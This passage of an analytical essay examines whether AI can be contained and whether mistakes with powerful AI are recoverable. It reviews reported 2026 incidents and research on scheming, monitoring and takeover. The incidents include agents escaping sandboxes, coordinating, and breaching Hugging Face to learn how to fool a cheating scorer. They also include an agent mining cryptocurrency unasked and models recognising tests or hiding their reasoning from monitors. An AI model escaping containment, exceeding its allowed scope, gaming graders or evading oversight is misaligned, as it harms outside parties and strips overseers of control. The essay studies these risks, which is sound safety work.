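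Luuk accepts that software lets a system run trials quickly and in parallel, so the argument about slow experiments is weakest in the digital world. This concession matters most for containment because getting out of a sandbox is a digital task. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. This is one company leader's forecast, but even if it is badly wrong, the need for slow physical experiments would do little to prevent such a takeover. However, a contained system's keepers may be watching, and a single failed attempt could end its search for a way out, a disadvantage that an ordinary program searching for bugs doesn't have.

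### Whether every complex system has a findable flaw

Luuk also considers the premise that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw leading to critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk concedes that if this is true, safety through control is ultimately futile and only alignment is left. Step 3 of the containment argument depends on something close to this premise, at least for the channels that people would actually build.

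It is plausible that any box built to contain an AI would have flaws, since people regularly find serious ones in large programs that experts have used for years. It does not follow that a more intelligent AI would find them. Luuk points out that the AI would have to locate a flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do each of these depends on how the particular box was built.

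Intelligence does not make every search feasible. LeCun reminded Manyika that most interesting search problems become intractable as they grow. A salesman visiting ten cities can choose among 181,440 round trips, and with twenty cities there are about 6 × 10^16. But this limit applies to blind search for the best answer in the hardest cases. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can use knowledge of common human mistakes to decide where to look.

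Several barriers are better than one, but how much better depends on how easily the system can defeat each of them. If a system has a 50% chance of defeating each of three independent barriers, it gets through all three 12.5% of the time. If its chance against each is 99%, it gets through 97% of the time. Adding barriers works well against a human-level system but may help very little against a superhuman one, especially if all the barriers share the same flaw.

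The premise covers only complex systems, so simple barriers may still work. Leaving out a cable, for example, is a barrier with far fewer hidden flaws than an operating system. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring physical keys or approval from several people before any critical action. Physical keys are the safer of these two measures, because people are complex systems too. Developers would need to set up such barriers in advance. In a fast takeoff, Luuk argues, no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as it improved itself.

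## What have real containment failures shown?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. Agents running those models escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several other systems got further than their operators intended that year, but the July attack has the fullest public record, and much of the debate is about how to interpret it.

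### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first stray message to 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents used that service to install software. Many of them were supposed to work alone and offline, but on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not realise that agents were using the service to leave each other messages.

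On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI's security team closed a known hole, removed exposed login credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, to measure the most the agents could do. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

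Agents that were stuck began looking for help outside. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The next day, a Saturday, agents broke into the company's servers and spread through several of its internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then went back to attacking OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrative control of one of its research clusters.

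Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used a model they could run on their own computers.

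Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part the next day.

### What the agents were after

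OpenAI then invited in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

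The investigators found that many of the agents were trying to avoid being caught cheating, although OpenAI's first account said that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and many hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' attempts.

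OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the string they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

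OpenAI limited the inquiry largely to 7–13 July, which left out most of the early warning signs and the later attack on its own network. It also had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators could not question the main model, and the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models were conspiring. The investigators also say they could not rule out deception by the models that helped them.

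The figures for motive are therefore tentative. The scale of the activity is more certain, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. California sued the company in November.

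OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, but it had not run them on these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also concluded that giving the models the software and instructions that surround them in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

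These figures come from OpenAI, which had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. They are good evidence that known methods could have stopped this attack, but weaker evidence about a different kind of attack, or about models that have learned to keep incriminating plans out of their written reasoning.

### Whether anyone had asked the system to get out

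Any escape is evidence that an AI can escape, but it is evidence of motive only if nobody asked the AI to do it. Popular accounts of the other cases in 2026 often don't make this distinction clear.

Anthropic's best-known case became public in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. According to the card, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The escape shows that the model could follow a difficult instruction. The posts are better evidence of a problem with its aims, though a much less dramatic one than trying to escape without being told to.

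A case at Alibaba that drew wide attention in March came closer to a spontaneous escape. Researchers training an agent called ROME reported that the company's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. They traced the traffic to the agent, which, without being instructed to, had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency.

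Anthropic later found four more incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

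Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames those incidents, and one at the UK AI Security Institute, on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

| Case | Was the system meant to be isolated? | Had anyone asked it to get out? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME, widely reported in March | Yes, during training | No | The company's firewall flagged the traffic |
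| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Yes, apart from a few approved services | Yes | The model sent the message it had been told to send |
| OpenAI's agents, July | Yes, apart from installing software | No | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Four Claude incidents, disclosed July to September | Yes, but the environment was online by mistake | No | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, August | No, testers had given it internet access | Not applicable | The institute reported it |

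Only the first three rows involve a system getting past a working barrier. In the four Claude incidents the barrier was missing, and in the last case the testers had chosen not to have one. Those cases are still relevant to containment, because a barrier that someone forgets to put in place is as useless as one that a system defeats. But they provide no evidence that a smarter system would be harder to contain.

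### Two readings of July

People who accept the containment argument can find most of its steps in the July incident. The agents needed a way to install software to do their work, and they exploited that channel. Nobody had told them to leave. They were pursuing a good score, and internet access, credentials and allies all seemed useful for getting one. They did this without being superintelligent, and when OpenAI's security team closed one hole, the agents found another within days.

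The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, they reached milestones together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some took on experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. Testing one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this.

Sceptics can reply that the sandbox that failed was a poor one. It depended on a service that was connected to the internet and did not isolate its users from one another. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, left its monitors off and failed to act on signs that its own staff had seen in May. The models' hacking ability was hardly surprising, since the test was meant to measure it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that models are especially capable of such operations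 when developers remove their restrictions. People also regained control. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they broke in, and OpenAI stopped its tests on the day of its alert. LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes fits this reading.

The sceptics are right about these faults, but most became obvious only afterwards. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, and on 21 July it was still describing the test environment as highly isolated. If a leading developer cannot recognise a poor sandbox until something gets out of it, the advice to build a better one comes too late to prevent the escape.

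The recovery was also partly luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. The attack was therefore already much weaker when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. But agents spent the next six days working their way into OpenAI's network.

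Still, the recovery matters for step 5 of the argument, which says that people could not bring an escaped system back. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. Some agents that lost access to Hugging Face decided to wait until it came back. Others had volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, which does not suggest a strong drive to survive. A system that copied itself elsewhere or resisted being shut down would be a much harder test of whether people can recover from an escape.

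The July incident is therefore strong evidence for the practical version of the claim that AI cannot be contained. Agents well short of superintelligence escaped a leading developer's containment, and another company noticed first. The incident also supports the claim that developers do not try hard enough, since OpenAI had monitoring tools that it had not switched on. But it barely supports step 5.

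### How much control people lost

Whether the July incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. The definition in a bill before the US Senate covers any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, if this could harm humanity. The July agents might well meet that definition. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", and the July agents would not meet that requirement.

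Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale that rates an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature on these two axes, using economic damage as a stand-in for severity, and distinguished three degrees.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The damage falls below the level at which the US government treats an event as national in scale.
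- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

All the 2026 incidents described here were deviations. The July incident was the most serious because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test and lasted more than a week. But Hugging Face expelled the agents within days, and nobody has reported damage near the national threshold.

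The scale measures what happened, but the same break-in could have ended much worse. The agents had gained broad access to a platform from which many developers download models, and they used that access to look for clues about a test. Agents with a different goal might have tampered with those models, which would have been more damaging and much harder to undo.

The scale also has no clear place near the top for a future in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Step 5 covers that future as well as extinction.

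### What the experiments add

Incidents show what can happen, but not how often or under what conditions. Experiments could help with both, if they were good enough. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control. It focuses on systems that actively resist oversight and leaves out cases where people gradually hand over their decisions.

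Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these criteria counted as "speculative". One that mostly raised concerns counted as "weakly" plausible or implausible, and one that mostly passed as "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on what it had found. The researchers then combined the studies of each property into an overall rating.

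| Property | What it means | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Carrying the wrong goal from training into new situations | Weakly plausible |
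| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or change | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grades the evidence, not the probability, and means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. A rigorous experiment that found a model deceiving people in 1 of 100 trials could earn a higher grade than a flawed one that found deception in 90. Autonomous replication is rated "speculative" because only two studies tested it and their results disagreed.

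Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence did not earn a higher grade. But no study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a system replicate itself across the internet to see whether it could.

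The assessment covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the incidents of 2026, which had some of the realism that the experiments lacked. In July, agents hacked a reward on real infrastructure, against a real company. But OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, told them to hack and given them some impossible tasks, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would behave this way. It would probably strengthen the rating for reward hacking more than that for self-preservation.

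### Low risk because of limited ability

Developers have to decide whether to keep using a model before better studies are available. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's current models was low. Its argument links claims about what the models could do in secret, how likely they were to have dangerous aims, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm if they had such aims.

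The report describes catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown, which is when containment would matter most. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

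METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

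The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Such a review might be expected to favour the company, which makes its criticisms more telling.

Its reasoning is also less reassuring than its conclusion, because if limited ability keeps the risk low, each more capable model weakens the case. Good containment might keep the risk low as models improved, provided that the containment improved too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

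## Is there a point after which mistakes cannot be corrected?

If the risk is low because current systems have limited ability, a more capable system might fail in a way that nobody could recover from. In July, OpenAI was able to stop its agents and learn from what they had done. The conclusion about timing depends on step 5 of the argument, which is that people would have no such opportunity once a sufficiently capable system got out.

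Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system, because a failure would kill everyone. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from having no second try. He expects that people with unlimited retries would find out within a century which ideas worked. He thinks that if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

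He compares the contents of that textbook to a discovery about neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to process signals between layers. Researchers eventually adopted a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and works far better. The methods that would make superintelligence safe may be equally simple, and people could still miss them on the first attempt.

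### Three engineering failures

Yudkowsky defends the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published on 4 May 2026. He relies mainly on three historical cases.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Nobody could go there to fix it, but its designers had built it to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to undo the mistake. The engineers never regained contact.

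Yudkowsky argues that the radio link did not make the lander as easy to fix as a car on Earth, because engineers could not use the link to repair a fault in the link itself. The equivalent for an AI system is whatever people use to correct it, such as monitoring, retraining and the off switch.

Viking 1 lost its link by accident, but an AI system might have a reason to attack the link that lets its developer correct it. Christiano describes such a reason in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return to the Alignment Research Center. Developers penalise bad behaviour in training, but this may produce systems that simply try harder to avoid the penalty. If such a system misbehaved, its developer would try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain it. The system would have reason to prevent all three, and Christiano thinks that very powerful and widely used systems probably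 could.

The second case is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced such a long period of weightlessness.

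France built the Maginot Line, the third case, to stop the kind of German attack it had faced in the First World War. France left gaps in the line where it thought other defences would be enough. One was the Ardennes forest, which French commanders expected to delay an army for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly, with aircraft protecting them from bombing, and France fell. Some of what the French commanders had learned from experience was wrong.

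*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) adds the example of Castle Bravo, the 1954 US test of a hydrogen bomb. The bomb's designers expected a 6-megaton explosion, but it was 15 megatons. The unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

These cases show that capable experts can be badly wrong the first time they do something for real. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky and Nielsen chose them because they were failures. The same cases also include successes. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before the fatal update, and Germany also had a single try at the 1940 invasion, and its plan succeeded. People also recovered from all these failures. NASA sent more probes to Mars, and France regained its independence because other countries were still fighting. Step 5 requires a failure that leaves nobody able to bring about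 a recovery.

### Why safe tests may mislead

Yudkowsky's main argument is that tests people can survive are fundamentally different from the situation they are meant to prepare for. Any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that couldn't. A weaker AI that reasons well will know that it can't kill everyone, and may behave well for that reason. Similarly, a clever thief would repay a ten-dollar loan, so repayment doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a billion.

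*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a system could succeed in going rogue. Developers need the system to behave well in those situations but can safely test it only in others.

There is already some evidence that AI systems behave differently when they are watched. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in the company's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

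In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous. For example, a system has no reason to decide whether to overthrow its developers until it expects to win. Researchers can try to provoke such problems early, but he thinks this would work only if they predicted all the dangerous ones, reproduced them realistically, and found solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared. He also warns that many problems may appear at once after a sudden gain in ability. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Evolution shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, and they invented contraception only after their abilities had grown very quickly by evolutionary standards.

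### Why the phrase proves little by itself

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that critical tries are very common. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, since they could not learn from their mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. They drink it anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is also a critical try if there is any chance of it setting off an eruption that ends humanity.

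By definition, people can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. So every existential risk, even a negligible one, involves a first critical try. To show that the risk from AI is worrying, Yudkowsky also has to show that failure is reasonably likely.

Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do so by practising in safer situations similar enough to the real one. He therefore thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a separate claim, that safer situations cannot teach people enough about the dangerous one.

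Surviving a critical try does not always require skill, either. If volcanologists gave the experiment a 10% chance of causing an eruption, going ahead would be reckless, but the volcano might be safe whatever they did. Similarly, developers might not know whether a system is only pretending to be aligned, even though their training method never produces such systems. They would survive without having solved the problem, but they would have taken a terrible risk.

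Carlsmith wrote this while working at Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic, an AI developer, to help design the character of its model, Claude.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, the systems could not take over even if they tried, but afterwards people are safe only if the systems choose not to. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain this advantage.

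| Kind | When AI systems have it | What disaster would require | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from other AI systems | That system tries | Plausibly avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single system |
| Coordination | A group could take over together and is able to coordinate | The whole group tries, in coordination | Harder to avoid, though people could delay it |
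| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose power if a group of systems all sought it within a short period, even separately | They all do so within that period | Harder still, since preventing coordination would not be enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | They all do so within that longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have more time to correct each case |

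The first two are linked because people may need AI to defend themselves against AI. Suppose agent A could take over if nothing opposed it, so people use agent B to defend their networks, agent C to check A's work and agent D to help run their armed forces. A can no longer take over alone, but all four might succeed together. People could reduce this danger by relying more on human guards, ordinary software and AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own. Carlsmith doubts this would be enough if development continues, and thinks some group of systems will probably be able to take over eventually.

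Even then, the four agents might be unable to conspire, particularly if people monitored every channel between them. The July incident is discouraging on this point, because the agents on OpenAI's message board were far less capable than the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

Cutting communication would not prevent the third kind. A war or natural disaster could weaken human institutions and give many systems a better chance of gaining power at once. One system's attempt could also prompt others to join in, either to share the gains or because they expected stricter controls if it failed. With the fourth kind, if one agent escaped in one country and another escaped elsewhere six months later, people might have dealt with the first by then.

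On this analysis, the deadline comes after the arrival of general AI. A human-level system with no decisive advantage could do serious damage, but people could still defeat it and learn from what it did. A defender of step 5 must therefore argue either that such systems would soon gain a decisive advantage, perhaps through a fast takeoff, or that people would give them one by putting them in charge of important institutions.

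The deadline may also be hard to recognise. The probability that a takeover attempt would succeed could rise gradually from one system to the next, without anyone noticing when it became dangerous. Carlsmith adds that relying on a system's inability to do something can itself be a critical try. If a developer assessed a much more capable model the way METR's reviewers assessed Anthropic's current ones, and was wrong about its limits, it might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

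One of Carlsmith's readers objected that people could lose control before any AI system had a decisive advantage. For example, they might hand more and more decisions to AI because it was profitable. Switching the systems off would still be technically possible, but for political and economic reasons people would never do it, so mistakes would become permanent.

### Surviving more than one

Passing the first critical try would not end the danger, since developers might then build a more powerful system that could also take over. Suppose there are ten critical tries in succession, and each has a 5% chance of failure if people survive the ones before it. The chance of surviving them all is

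0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

A 5% risk of catastrophe that seems tolerable once becomes a 40% risk when people take it ten times. If they learned enough from each success to halve the next risk, the total risk over all ten would be about 10%.

The risk could also be lower if the 5% reflects uncertainty about a single fact. For example, there might be a 5% chance that a training method always produces hostile systems and a 95% chance that it never does. Surviving the first try would then show that the method doesn't produce hostile systems, so the overall chance of surviving all ten tries would be 95%. But this holds only if the later systems are similar enough to the first for the same fact to apply.

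### The dispute about learning beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and said Yudkowsky often confused the two claims. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding neural networks.

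He also disputed that developers would have to make a sudden leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. They could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased, so each stage would be similar to the last. Deception might hide other problems, but researchers could study it in advance and, if they solved it, observe the problems it had been hiding.

Christiano thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He worried that companies would be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it. He thought this made the problem much harder institutionally but not much harder scientifically.

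Other critics say that people will get many tries at aligning AI. They argue that general AI systems already exist but are too weak to take over, and that each new model gives developers more evidence about alignment. The first system that could defeat humanity would come at the end of a long series, so it seems odd to call it a first try.

Yudkowsky replies that a project can allow many small attempts and still offer only one chance overall. An entrepreneur can redesign a shoe many times, but usually gets only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. France could survive losing individual fights, but it had no second chance after losing the campaign. Gradual change also does not guarantee enough time to learn. The German army crossed the Ardennes one battalion at a time, and France still could not rebuild its defences before the next battalion arrived.

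Yudkowsky gives the same answer to the suggestion that several superintelligences would restrain one another. The plan might work, but if it failed, nobody would be left to try another. He also denies having said that people can learn nothing beforehand. *AGI Ruin* does say that they can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems, although most of its list is about why that information may not be enough.

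Both sides think there could be a first critical try and that work on weaker systems can teach people something. They disagree about how much of what people learn this way will still hold when the systems are dangerous. Yudkowsky expects the change from weaker to dangerous systems to be far greater than the change from NASA's laboratories to space, particularly since researchers understand the inside of an AI system much less well than NASA understood space.

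In a reply to the essay, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks said that each level of capability carries some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which preparation with less capable systems can substantially reduce. How much preparation helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks said the essay did not change this view, because it clarified that people could prepare but did not estimate how much the preparation would achieve.

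The historical cases show that experience from safer conditions can be inadequate, but Marks is right that they can't show how much will carry over from one AI model to the next. Christiano's argument from gradual training has a gap too. Even if a system's intelligence grows smoothly, its behaviour could change suddenly, because a patient system would behave well until it expected a takeover to succeed. However, Carlsmith thinks that people might catch impatient or clumsy systems attempting a takeover too soon, and learn from that.

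### How far alignment training carries over

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training a model to behave well in one kind of situation and measuring how it behaves in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before the extra training. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

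| What the extra training text contained | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

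The last kind of training was the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet it worked as well as the largest set of close imitations, using about 1/28 as much text. It also did best on a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

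These results support Christiano's view that experiments can teach researchers something useful about alignment. Training that explained the reasons for good behaviour carried over to new situations better than training on examples alone. But the experiments also give an example of what Yudkowsky fears. Training directly on situations like the tests improved the scores so much that a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved, yet it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

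Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can happen in a released model. Anthropic trained it on imitations of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations very different from the tests it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is also the model Nanda described as recognising when it was being tested, so there were at least two reasons to distrust its nearly perfect score.

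OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI between its initial and final training. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they did not carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments used different models and documents, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that success with one model is weak evidence that a similar method will work on another.

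*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. This gives developers a way to influence how a model generalises, but it also means that the examples in alignment training do not by themselves determine how the model will behave in other situations.

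Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on new tests and, most encouragingly, on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and no model had a real chance to take over in any of the tests.

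By December 2026, Anthropic's own assessment was less optimistic than the May experiments might suggest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. People may also find it harder to notice when the training has failed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

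None of this evidence comes from a system that could have defeated humanity, so it cannot directly test Yudkowsky's claim about that final change. It does undermine confidence in either extreme, because some lessons clearly carry over to new situations and somewhat larger models, while others fail even between two tests of the same model. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work as models become more capable.

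Researchers who know this evidence well are still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he is still very worried about future ones. Christiano now says that modern systems are not aligned with what people intend. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. Even if the methods could work in principle, he thinks developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

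Christiano has also come to doubt that watching the methods fail would show people how to fix them. He thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over the US government might differ only in capability. If so, people can learn from weaker systems that the danger is real without finding a solution that would work on stronger ones.

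## Is safety research worth more early or late?

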